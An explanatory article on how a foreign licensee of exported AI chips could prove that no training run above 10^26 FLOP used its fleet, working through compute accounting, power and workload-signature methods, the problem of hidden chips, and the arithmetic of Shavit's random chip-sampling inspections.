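# Proving that a fleet of exported AI chips was not used for prohibited training

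## What the licensee has to prove

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, because whoever operates enough of them can build powerful AI systems. A government could refuse a sale outright, or it could grant a foreign company an export licence on the condition that nobody trains a very large AI model on the chips. The *licensee* is the company that holds the licence and operates the chips. The *verifier* is the government or third party that checks the licensee's conduct. The *fleet* is all the AI chips that the licensee owns or controls, wherever they are. At the end of the year, the licensee has to show that nobody trained such a model on the chips.

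Researchers discuss such a licence as a possibility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that checking how buyers use exported chips could replace export bans on whole countries and let American chip companies earn more. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a hypothetical agreement between the US and Chinese governments on a list of permitted uses. The training ban examined here is also hypothetical, and does not paraphrase the US chip export rule of November 2026 or any other published text.

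### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell lines or Google's TPU, is a processor specialised for doing huge numbers of simple calculations at once. One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so operators link thousands of them in a data centre to form a cluster that can work on one job.

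Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a language model. In the first stage, pretraining, the chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to Shavit, large training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months and repeat this update thousands or millions of times. The Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Both stages change the weights, so both count as part of a *training run*. *Inference* is the use of a finished model to compute answers, which leaves the weights unchanged.

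The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. There are two common ways to estimate the total. Someone who knows the model can count about six operations per weight for each word-piece of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion word-pieces, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Epoch AI lists. Someone who knows the hardware can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reached (the *utilisation*) and the time they ran.

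When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. On models whose training compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch also found 22 models that it believed were under 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently place there. A verifier therefore cannot expect to determine whether a training run exceeded a compute limit by examining the finished model from outside, so the evidence has to come from the chips or the developer's records.

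Owning the chips doesn't show whether a company trained models on them, since companies use the same hardware for training and inference. The hardware also doesn't show whether a training run was permitted. Shavit points out that training a model for a benign purpose and training one for a criminal purpose differ at most in code and data, and compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. If the licence limits the size of training runs, a permitted run and a prohibited one may differ only in how long they lasted and how many chips they used.

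### The wording of the claim

With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a period of one year, the licensee's claim reads:

> Between 1 January and 31 December, nobody used any chip in the licensee's fleet, alone or together with other chips, for any part of a training run of 10^26 FLOP or more.

The condition uses the word "nobody" because fleet owners often rent out their chips, and a customer's prohibited training run breaks the condition just as the licensee's own would. Because the condition also covers "any chip in the fleet", the proof depends on a complete list of chips. Perfect records for 92,000 chips don't show how another 8,000 that the licensee left off the list were used.

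"Together with other chips" covers *pooling*, in which chips at several sites or belonging to several owners share one run. A licensee might supply a tenth of the computing for a prohibited run while the rest happens on hardware that no verifier monitors. The claim is therefore meaningful only if the 10^26 covers the whole run, not just the licensee's tenth. Unmonitored hardware does exist. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his monitoring scheme needs, and that governments might be unable even to locate some of them. In his view, these chips set a lower bound on the size of run his scheme could reliably detect.

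The phrase "a training run of 10^26 FLOP" also needs a counting rule. A developer can stop a run, save the weights and resume months later, so ten sessions of 10^25 FLOP on the same weights must count as one run of 10^26 FLOP. Otherwise, developers could evade the limit by splitting up their runs. It is less clear whether to count the original training when a licensee downloads someone else's model and trains it further. Counting it would make even light further training of a large model a violation, but excluding it would give the licensee a large head start. The licence would have to specify which rule applies. The arithmetic below uses the more lenient rule and counts only the computing that the licensee and any partners add.

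A smaller problem is that a run from November to February may stay under the limit in each calendar year, so the claim covers "any part" of a run whose total exceeds the limit. Shavit's inspections are meant to reveal violating runs from the past few months, so a claim about a full year would probably require several rounds of inspections.

### Positive and negative claims

One good record can support a different statement, such as "the licensee trained this model on this data, in this way, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP." In Shavit's design, the developer keeps a transcript of each run, containing the training data, the settings and copies of the weights saved during training. The developer and verifier can then check together, without exposing the developer's secrets, that retraining from the transcript would produce the weights the chips had logged. If the check succeeds, the statement holds regardless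 of what the rest of the fleet was doing at the time.

No single record can prove that the licensee never used the chips for prohibited training. Even if the licensee hands over a thousand genuine training transcripts, it could have done another run and either kept no transcript or withheld it. Finding one prohibited run would refute the licensee's claim, but an inspection that finds none supports the claim only to the extent that it would have detected such a run.

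Baker and colleagues base their framework on dividing the verifier's job into two parts. The first is to check that *declared* uses of computing, meaning those the operator reports, are what the operator says they are and comply with the rules. The second is to establish that there are no *undeclared* uses, which requires accounting for the use of every known data centre and making sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. An honest licensee can do a lot to help verify its declared uses and account for its known data centres. It can do much less to help rule out hidden chips, because the verifier would have to search for sites that the licensee says do not exist.

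The halves are connected, though. Shavit proposes to prove that no violating run happened, in part by proving which other runs did happen. This is the idea behind *compute accounting*, which checks whether verified, permitted work accounts for nearly all the computing the fleet could have done. He combines it with inspections of a random sample of chips.

Some published assessments of what a verifier can establish sound more encouraging than this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, lists the amount of computing and its split between training and inference among the things outsiders can verify today or in the near future. That may well be right for a cluster the operator has shown the verifier, but it does not by itself cover chips missing from the list. The Board also acknowledges disagreement over the stronger tools.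 It collected expert estimates of what it would take to build verification into the hardware that is good enough for use between states, and they range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

### What kind of cheat the verifier should expect

Shavit models the party under inspection as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This fits a licensee reasonably well, since a company caught cheating can expect to lose its licence and its access to more chips.

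Under this assumption, the licensee lets inspectors in and files its *declaration*, the report of which chips it has and what they did, because refusing would give it away. Baker and colleagues note that rules can define non-cooperation as a violation in its own right, so that the verifier need not prove what lies behind the refusal. The remaining danger is a declaration that looks complete but isn't. Shavit wants his system to hold up even when a state's hackers help the licensee cheat. That standard is demanding, but it is hard to avoid if the licensee's home government would like to see the model built.

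The model does not cover a licensee that is willing to be caught, which could train openly and accept the loss of its licence. The verifier would know about the breach, but that might not help much, since Shavit observes that people can copy the weights of a finished AI model undetectably. Evidence is therefore much more useful in the second week of a run than six months after it ends.

An honest licensee has trade secrets and customers' data to protect, so most proposals accept that it should not have to reveal its models, data or code to the verifier.

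### An example fleet

How hard the claim is to prove depends heavily on the size of the forbidden run relative to the fleet. Suppose a licensee has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about what Nvidia's H100 reaches with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 per day. A *chip-day* is one chip available for one day. A forbidden run of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million of the 36.5 million chip-days the fleet has in a year.

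| Size of run | Chip-days | Time on the whole fleet | Share of the fleet's year | Chips needed if the run lasts all year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.29 million | 2.9 days | 0.8% | about 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 29 days | 8% | about 7,900 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 29 million | 289 days | 79% | about 79,000 |

The two smaller sizes match regulatory thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and that the US AI Diffusion Framework used 10^26 FLOP to identify "controlled models".

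A run of 10^27 would displace most of the fleet's other work, and even rough bookkeeping ought to expose it. A run of 10^25 would take the whole fleet about three days, or 0.8% of the year, which could easily be hidden among idle hours, repairs and crashed jobs. A run of 10^26 is awkward because the licensee could give it about one chip in thirteen for a year and use the rest for permitted work, as the last column shows. The 8,000 chips missing from the list a few paragraphs back would have been just enough for such a run.

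These figures depend on the assumptions. At 20% utilisation, the run of 10^26 FLOP needs twice as many chip-days and takes 16% of the fleet's year. Epoch AI writes that, as a rough rule, halving numerical precision doubles a chip's speed, which would cut the share to 4% at the original utilisation. Fleet size matters more than utilisation or precision. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At the original utilisation and precision, it could finish the same run in under two days.

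### How large frontier runs are now

Estimates of the computation used to train current leading models vary by a factor of ten or more. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, reports that OpenAI used nearly 10^27 operations to train GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, compared with 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 three years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26, including reinforcement learning, and many used considerably less, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

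Repeating GPT-6 Astra's training would take the example fleet most of a year, so the licensee should find it comparatively easy to show that this didn't happen. But many of the 2026 Claude models would have been legal under a limit of 10^26 FLOP. backslashN thinks this looks like really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Nesov replies that it depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need, and guesses that matching one of Anthropic's strongest models would still take about 10^26 FLOP, even with the efficiency gains of 2026.

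If Nesov is roughly right, a limit of 10^26 is close to the level that matters. A government that wanted more margin would have to set a lower limit, and the lower the limit, the harder the licensee's proof. Waiting may not make the proof easier. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but better methods also keep reducing how much a developer needs to reach any given level of ability, and the licensee would have to rule out those smaller runs.

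## The logic of ruling out an undeclared run

If a prohibited run used any of the licensee's chips, those chips are either on the declared list or missing from it. If they are on the list, the run either appears in the declaration, perhaps under a false description, or it doesn't. The licensee's claim therefore holds if three statements are true:

1. Everything the licensee declared is accurate and complies with the licence.
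2. The declared chips did no undeclared work, or too little to matter.
3. The licensee has no undeclared chips, or too few to matter.

Baker and colleagues reach these statements by subdividing declared and undeclared uses. They adapted the scheme from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. They treat accuracy and compliance as separate tasks because a licensee can fail at one without failing at the other. It might inaccurately describe a training run as inference, or it might accurately report twelve sessions of 10^25 FLOP on the same weights and hope that the verifier doesn't add them up.

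The conclusion follows only if all three statements are true. Perfect accounts for the declared chips, for example, don't rule out a run on chips left off the list. In practice the verifier won't be certain of any of the statements, so it can't be certain of the conclusion either.

### The weakest part

A licensee that wants to cheat will choose the method that the verifier is least likely to detect. Suppose the verifier would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, undeclared work on declared chips 90% of the time, and hidden chips 30% of the time. The chance of catching a cheat is about 30%, and catching undeclared work on declared chips 99% of the time wouldn't change it. Baker and colleagues treat this as an approximation, since the method least likely to be detected may also be the most expensive. For instance, training on hidden chips for a year would mean buying about 8,000 more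 chips at tens of thousands of dollars each.

Hidden chips are probably the weakest part of the proof. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that finding them is the first task to become infeasible as the forbidden run gets smaller, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. They say satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over a year needs about 7,900 chips, so it could fit in a site small enough for satellites to miss.

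Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, partly because Epoch looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to specific companies. These worldwide figures probably overstate the difficulty of accounting for a single licensee's chips, since the verifier knows which chips it approved for export, but it may not know about chips the licensee bought elsewhere.

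### Small violations that add up

The argument about the weakest part assumes that the licensee cheats in only one way. It could instead split up the 2.9 million chip-days of a 10^26 FLOP run. It could hide a million by exaggerating its descriptions of permitted jobs, leave a million as unexplained hours on declared chips, and run the rest on about 2,500 hidden chips. Each amount is less than 3% of the fleet's chip-days for the year, so checks designed to detect a missing 8% would miss all three.

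Baker and colleagues suggest using a lower threshold for each part than for the whole, such as half the limit when there are two parts. With three ways to cheat, the verifier would have to detect about a third of a run in each, or 2.6% of the fleet's annual computing capacity.

Accounting for the fleet's time can rule out a large contribution to a run shared with an outside partner, but no fixed margin of this kind can rule out every small one. If the partner supplies nine tenths of a 10^26 FLOP run, the licensee's share is 10^25 FLOP, or 0.8% of the fleet's annual compute, and the partner could reduce that share by supplying more. However, a partner with that much unmonitored hardware hardly needs the licensee. Evidence against small contributions has to come from another source, such as an interconnect limit.

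### Incapable chips, or chips busy with something else

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to show that chips the verifier knows about took no part in a large training run. The licensee can show that the chips could not have done the training, or that enough of their time went to other work.

Chips can be incapable of prohibited training because they have no power, there are too few of them, or they are of a type that is very inefficient at training. An interconnect limit could also divide a fleet into small groups, of 128 chips in one example, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside. Evidence that chips are incapable is attractive because the verifier doesn't need to know what the chips did, read the licensee's code, or know how efficiently the permitted jobs ran.

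Excluding chips in this way is getting harder, though. As methods for training across distant sites improve, a site with 5,000 chips that couldn't train a large model alone may be able to help train one. Scher and Thiergart therefore think verifiers may have to monitor fairly small data centres too. They also warn that buyers could probably adapt some chips sold for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia, to training without much effort. Switching the chips off would rule out training, but the licensee couldn't use them for anything else either.

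If the chips remain capable of training, the licensee has to account for enough of their time that the unexplained time is too short for a prohibited run.

### Compute accounting, step by step

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure processors that monitor AI chips, applies compute accounting to nearly the same problem: a developer wants to prove that it has trained no model above some FLOP limit. For the example fleet, the procedure would go roughly like this:

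1. The verifier counts the chip-days available, which is 36.5 million for the year. Electricity meters on the servers, protected by seals and cameras, show when the chips were active. If chips were idle or disconnected, the verifier subtracts that time.
2. The licensee declares its jobs, and the verifier re-runs randomly chosen pieces of them to confirm that they really happened.
3. The verifier calculates how many operations the confirmed jobs required, and checks that no group of training jobs forms a single run above the limit.
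4. It converts those operations into chip-days.
5. It subtracts the result from the chip-days available and compares the remainder with the 2.9 million that a prohibited run needs, or with a smaller figure to leave a margin.

A meter can show that a chip was busy, but not how many useful operations it performed, and most of the difficulty lies in converting one to the other. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the software. They describe three methods of dealing with this.

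### Assuming an efficiency

The simplest method is to assume that the licensee ran its declared jobs efficiently:

> chip-days accounted for = operations in declared jobs ÷ (peak operations per chip per day × assumed utilisation)

"Utilisation" here means model FLOP utilisation, which counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high value. If the verifier assumed 40% and the licensee actually reached 50%, the licensee could finish its declared work in 80% of the year. The declared work would still appear to account for the whole year, and the licensee could use the remaining 7.3 million chip-days for something else.

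Assuming a high utilisation creates the opposite problem, because an honest licensee can appear to have hidden a run. Suppose the verifier assumes 50% utilisation, and the licensee spends the whole year on permitted work at 40%. The fleet performs 1.26 × 10^27 operations. At 50% utilisation these would have taken 29.2 million chip-days, which leaves 7.3 million chip-days, a fifth of the year's total, unexplained. That is enough for about two and a half prohibited runs.

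The table shows how the gap changes with the licensee's actual utilisation when the verifier assumes 50%. The last column uses the 2.9 million chip-days that a run of 10^26 FLOP takes at 40% utilisation.

| Utilisation achieved | Share of the year unexplained | Chip-days unexplained | Prohibited runs that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 21.9 million | 7.6 |
| 30% | 40% | 14.6 million | 5.0 |
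| 40% | 20% | 7.3 million | 2.5 |
| 45% | 10% | 3.7 million | 1.3 |
| 48% | 4% | 1.5 million | 0.5 |

To get the unexplained time below one run, the licensee has to reach 46% efficiency, which is within about 8% of the assumed figure. Compliance with a limit of 10^27 FLOP would be far easier to prove, because a run of that size takes 79% of the fleet's year and wouldn't fit even in the 60% gap of the top row. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the licensee would have to reach 49.6%, which is practically impossible.

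Real fleets may well be in the upper rows. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on large internal clusters at NVIDIA averaged about 20% utilisation over two weeks, although the company considers 35–50% healthy. A verifier therefore can't treat low efficiency as a sign of cheating.

Honest operators also miscount. One training job on 288 chips reported 54% utilisation, apparently among the best in the fleet, but hardware counters showed 26%. The software had used the wrong formula for an unusual model design and overstated the operations. In compute accounting, that mistake would have explained about twice as many chip-days as the job used, so the verifier should count the operations itself. It also can't rely on the "GPU utilization" figure in standard monitoring tools. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026)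 explains that this figure is the fraction of time a chip is active, so chips with equal values can be doing very different amounts of computing.

### Inferring operations from power

Computing takes energy, so a verifier could try to work out the number of operations from the electricity the chips draw:

> total operations = power × operations per unit of energy, added up over the year

It would then compare this total with the operations that the declared jobs explain:

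> operations accounted for = operations in declared jobs × allowance for repeated work

The verifier has to allow for repeated computation because chips often compute the same intermediate result twice during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP in which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. Without an allowance, the verifier could mistake honest repetition for hidden computing. But if it allows a factor of 1.5 and the licensee didn't repeat anything, the licensee can use the extra operations for something else. If half of the example fleet's 1.26 × 10^27 operations were training, the disputed amount would be about 3 × 10^26, or three prohibited runs. Inference doesn't normally involve this repetition, so power measurements work better for a fleet that mostly serves finished models than for one that mostly trains them.

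The number of operations per unit of energy is even more uncertain. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip stores them, and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all of these, and a meter outside the chip can't detect them. For one older chip manufacturing process, the energy per operation ranged from 0.03 to 100 trillionths of a joule.

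Researchers derived an upper bound on the hidden computing that a power record fails to exclude, and measured its inputs on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, the bound is 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for declared work. It can exceed full capacity because chips run faster in less precise number formats. In a test, the researchers hid computing equal to at least 0.41 of capacity. When they gave the verifier extra powers, such as re-running the declared work under the same operating conditions, the bound fell to 0.059 of capacity in the most restricted case.

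Even 0.059 of the example fleet's capacity would be enough for nearly two prohibited runs, since its full capacity over a year is about 3.2 × 10^27 operations and 5.9% of that is 1.9 × 10^26. The comparison is rough because the A100 is an older chip than the ones in the example. The bound also assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheater at once, and Kimpson and colleagues measured the amount of computing without testing whether anyone could train a model with it. However, they also assumed, in the verifier's favour, that the meter was perfect and that the declared work really took place. On this evidence, power readings alone can't support the licensee's claim at 10^26 FLOP, though they may help to narrow other estimates.

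### Matching physical signatures

The verifier can also avoid estimating operations altogether. Different jobs produce different patterns of power draw and data traffic over time, so it can count the hours in which the chips behaved as the declared jobs should:

> chip-days accounted for = chip-days whose measurements match a confirmed job

The advantage is that a licensee that spent a chip-day on permitted inference gets credit for the whole chip-day, even if the chip's utilisation was low. The verifier could run the declared jobs on similar chips of its own to learn what the patterns should look like. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could instead briefly read the licensee's code while recording measurements from its chips, and afterwards check only that new measurements stay close to the recorded ones.

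The method depends on the quality of those reference recordings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a detector fitted only to permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows with prohibited training. But it could miss such training without warning if the operator had corrupted the reference recording. Baker and colleagues also leave open whether someone could make a job use fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature, which would free chips that appear fully occupied.

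The methods can reinforce each other. If the licensee finds a way to run its jobs more efficiently than the verifier assumed, the signature may change and reveal it. However, assumed efficiency and power measurements don't combine well for training. The cautious assumption is high utilisation when the verifier relies on assumed efficiency, but no repeated work when it relies on power measurements. Baker and colleagues note that these two assumptions are inconsistent with each other.

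### How precisely anyone can size a training run

Methods based on assumed efficiency and on power measurements both rely on an estimate of the number of operations in the declared jobs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the two common ways of estimating a run's size, from the hardware and from the model. It reports that the two usually agree well but can differ by up to a factor of two, and stresses that both are approximations.

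A mismatch of that size is hard to attribute to fraud. Erben and colleagues suggest treating estimates more than ten times apart as evidence that a developer has broken its reporting duties. That threshold may be good enough to catch gross under-reporting of a known model, but it is much too loose to prove that there was no undeclared run. Suppose the licensee declared that training took half the example fleet's year, and the verifier had to accept estimates up to twice the true size. The licensee could have done the real training in a quarter of the year, leaving 9.1 million chip-days, enough for three prohibited runs.

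The factor of two comes from comparisons in which researchers had to guess some of the inputs. A verifier with protected access to the licensee's records should be much more accurate. For Llama 3.1-405B, whose design Meta published, a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% different from the simple formula's result. The same error over half a year of declared training on the whole fleet would still be enough to hide more than a third of a prohibited run.

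Several smaller errors come on top of that:

- Pedersen and colleagues found that chips perform on average 2–3% more operations than the mathematics requires when multiplying large, well-aligned tables of numbers, because they fill the tables up to fixed sizes.
- Meta saw its training speed vary by 1–2% with the time of day, according to Baker and colleagues.
- Hardware failures during the training of Llama 3 cost an estimated 1% of utilisation, according to Erben and colleagues.

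One per cent of the example fleet's year is 365,000 chip-days, which is more than a run of 10^25 FLOP needs. The verifier can correct for these effects if it knows about them and has detailed records. Erben and colleagues point out that in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, which makes separate logs for every chip unwieldy. They suggest that regulators accept averages instead. Averages are fine for estimating the size of one declared run, but they could conceal a few thousand chips doing something else.

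### Reducing the unexplained share

Baker and colleagues expect false alarms for honest operators and offer several remedies. One is to estimate more accurately what a good operator can achieve in practice, using data from similar jobs and clusters as well as theoretical models. In the worked example, assuming 42% instead of 50% would shrink the unexplained share from 20% to 5%. But a licensee that secretly reached 50% would then have 16% of the year for undeclared work, so a lower assumption helps only if the verifier has good reason to think it correct.

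The verifier could also help the licensee run its chips more efficiently. Baker and colleagues accept that this transfers technology, but think the gains are limited because 50% utilisation is already common in training. The clusters Pedersen and colleagues describe suggest the gains could be larger. Raising a fleet's utilisation from 20% to 40% gives the licensee as much extra computing as doubling its number of chips, and a government that restricts chip sales may not want to provide that increase.

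The licence could limit repeated work by setting a maximum ratio of performed to required operations, or forbid it entirely. That would remove one source of doubt from the power method, but Baker and colleagues expect a total ban to make training substantially less efficient.

Another option is to take extra measurements. Pedersen and colleagues estimate utilisation from the clock speed and matrix-multiplying activity that NVIDIA chips already report. In controlled tests the estimate came within two percentage points of the true figure, and across 608 real training jobs its correlation with the software's own figures was 0.78, out of a maximum of 1. An error of two points across the example fleet corresponds to about 6 × 10^25 operations, more than half a prohibited run. Random errors would largely cancel over thousands of jobs, but a consistent bias would remain. A more serious limitation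 is that the licensee operates the chips that produce the readings, and Kimpson and colleagues write that tamper-resistant ways of collecting such readings don't exist yet.

Where the licensee rents chips to customers, its bills offer a partial check. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that auditors multiply the number of chips a customer used by their peak speed, their active time and a utilisation figure, which is either a default or an estimate from power data. The auditors would then compare the result with the chip-hours on the customer's bill. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium and think the US government could introduce it within about a year. Customers could still spread a run over several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share information. The method also doesn't cover the licensee's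 own jobs, because the licensee doesn't bill itself for them.

Combining accounting with chips that are incapable of prohibited training may achieve more than any of these refinements. If an interconnect limit applied to 60,000 of the 100,000 chips, only the other 40,000 would need accounting. A 20% gap on those would be 2.9 million chip-days, enough for about one prohibited run, compared with two and a half if all 100,000 needed accounting. If the limit covered 80,000 chips, the gap would be enough for about half a run.

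### Non-AI work and experiments

Companies also use AI chips for non-AI work such as physics simulations, and a verifier needs a way to account for it. The operator can avoid the problem by moving such work to ordinary processors. For work that stays on AI chips, Baker and colleagues suggest re-running randomly chosen stretches of a simulation between saved states, as a verifier would with a training run. For a program that examines many separate items, such as possible drug designs, the verifier can repeat the analysis for a random sample. It could also recognise some programs as non-AI from their code or how they move data, or inspect work that isn't secret. Scher and Thiergart add that cryptocurrency mining produces a mathematical proof that the computation took place.

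Experiments are harder to deal with. Developers constantly start short training jobs to test ideas, change the code, and abandon most of the results. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving abandoned branches out when measuring the size of a finished model, since they contribute nothing to its weights. A licence could sensibly follow the same rule, but the licensee would still have to account for the chip-days those branches used. Poorly documented experiments would also be a natural place to hide sessions of one long run.

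Records of such work may be incomplete even in well-run companies. Pedersen and colleagues report that when NVIDIA reviewed the efficiency of its clusters, it had utilisation figures for only about 20% of the workloads. The company had a strong financial reason to collect the rest, but doing so meant changing each team's code.

A licensee could avoid part of the problem by confining its experiments to a small group of chips with restricted links to the others. Two thousand chips provide 730,000 chip-days a year, which is a quarter of what a prohibited run needs at the assumed speed, or half if lower precision doubles the speed. The verifier could therefore tolerate poor records for those chips and concentrate on the other 98,000. The arrangement wouldn't suit a company that uses a large part of its computing for research.

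For the rest of the fleet, Baker and colleagues point out that a ban on certain kinds of AI development doesn't require the verifier to confirm every detail of inference and other non-development work. The verifier can establish how much of the computing went to development and examine that part closely. A fleet that mainly serves customers would then be much easier to clear than a research fleet of the same size.

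Even an honest licensee that keeps careful records will have some chip-days it can't explain. Baker and colleagues recommend that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then inspect the cluster more intensively, for instance by re-running more of its jobs or interviewing more of its staff. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the licensee switch the chips off during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a licensee can't spread a prohibited run across many gaps that are each too small to punish.

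## How many chips an inspector must sample

Compute accounting requires explaining what all 100,000 chips did all year, and the unexplained compute is often enough for a prohibited run. Sampling requires much less information. A run of 10^26 FLOP occupies thousands of chips, and if each of them keeps a trace of its work, an inspector only has to find one of those chips. Shavit developed this idea in 2023, and later proposals for inspecting AI chips use the same approach.

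### Shavit's design

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds part of the weights and updates that part at every step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip at random moments and copies the weights in its memory. The licensee stores this copy, called a *weight snapshot*, while the chip keeps only the snapshot's *hash*, a short digital fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing it. The licensee can't swap in other weights later because their hash wouldn't match. The moments have to be random because a licensee that knew when the next snapshot was due could prepare for it.

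The checks then go as follows:

1. The licensee reports the hashes, and for each one it commits to a training transcript that explains where the weights came from. It has to do this for small runs too, because a fragment of the weights doesn't reveal the size of the run.
2. The verifier draws chips at random from its list of the fleet. It sends an inspector to them or has them brought to a neutral site.
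3. The inspector compares each chip's serial number with the one on the list, which shows that it is the right chip and that the licensee hasn't sold it.
4. The inspector reads the hashes from the chip and looks for physical signs of tampering.
5. The two sides check the transcript by re-running parts of the training on a small cluster that both trust, and the verifier works out the size of the run from it.

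Hardware security experts generally assume that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so an inspector can't rely on chips to report their logs remotely, even though that would be cheaper. Shavit argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice. An inspector can therefore catch the licensee by finding a chip from a prohibited run that either holds a snapshot no permitted run explains or shows signs of tampering.

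Later proposals still use sampling. Baker and colleagues would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. They also suggest devices outside the chip that log its communications, so that the verifier doesn't depend on firmware alone. How to check the transcripts is less settled. Other researchers had already fooled the original version of the method before Shavit adapted it, and he left a provably secure version as an open problem. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adds tests, but assumes that the developer hands over the whole transcript, which a company with trade secrets would be reluctant to do.

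Shavit also proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce, to prevent one long run from being reported as many short ones. Scher and Thiergart take up this rule and add that the order of the training data may have to be random too. A licence with such a rule would need an exception for further training of downloaded models, which doesn't start from random weights.

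### Deriving the sample size

The calculation below uses the example fleet but assumes that the chips train at full speed rather than at 40% utilisation. This assumption is cautious because the licensee would need fewer chips for a prohibited run, which leaves fewer for the inspector to find. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, and the inspector checks some of the chips every 30 days.

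1. At full speed a chip performs 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts a year needs 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^19 × 365), or about 3,170 chips. That is 3.17% of the fleet.
2. A chip that takes 0.1 snapshots a day has a chance of e^(−0.1 × 30), or 5%, of taking none in 30 days. At the first monthly check, 95% of the chips in the run therefore hold a snapshot from it. At later checks the share is higher.
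3. A single random draw finds a chip that was in the run and holds a snapshot with a probability of 3.17% × 95%, or 3.01%.
4. The chance that *n* draws all miss is (1 − 0.0301)^*n*.
5. To catch the run with probability *p*, the verifier needs this chance to be at most 1 − *p*, so *n* has to be at least ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0301).

For 90% confidence this gives 75.3, so the verifier has to inspect 76 chips a year, or six or seven a month. For 99% it gives 150.5, or 151 chips a year. Shavit's general formula for the number of chips *s* in each round of inspections is:

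> s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·m)))] × (m ÷ T)

*H* is the size of the run in FLOP, *T* is its length in days, *C* is the number of chips in the fleet, and *a* is the number of operations a chip performs per day. The chips take *f* snapshots a day, and *m* is the number of days between rounds.

The licensee gains little by using fewer chips for longer. If it used half as many chips for two years, each draw would be half as likely to hit the run, but the verifier would have twice as many draws. In the example, that lowers the chance of detection by about 0.2 percentage points. Shavit finds a reduction of less than 5% even for runs that last 100 times longer. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because the same total number of snapshots ends up on more chips.

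A snapshot from the first 10^26 operations of a run doesn't prove a violation, because the licensee could have stopped at the limit. Shavit therefore counts only the computing beyond the limit, and his guarantee covers runs of at least twice the permitted size. He thinks a smaller excess may not matter much, because models improve slowly with extra computing. A verifier that disagrees can put half the limit into the formula, which raises the required sample to 152 chips a year for 90% confidence and 304 for 99%. Some of the snapshots found would then come from runs that were still legal at the time, so the verifier would have to check how far those runs went.

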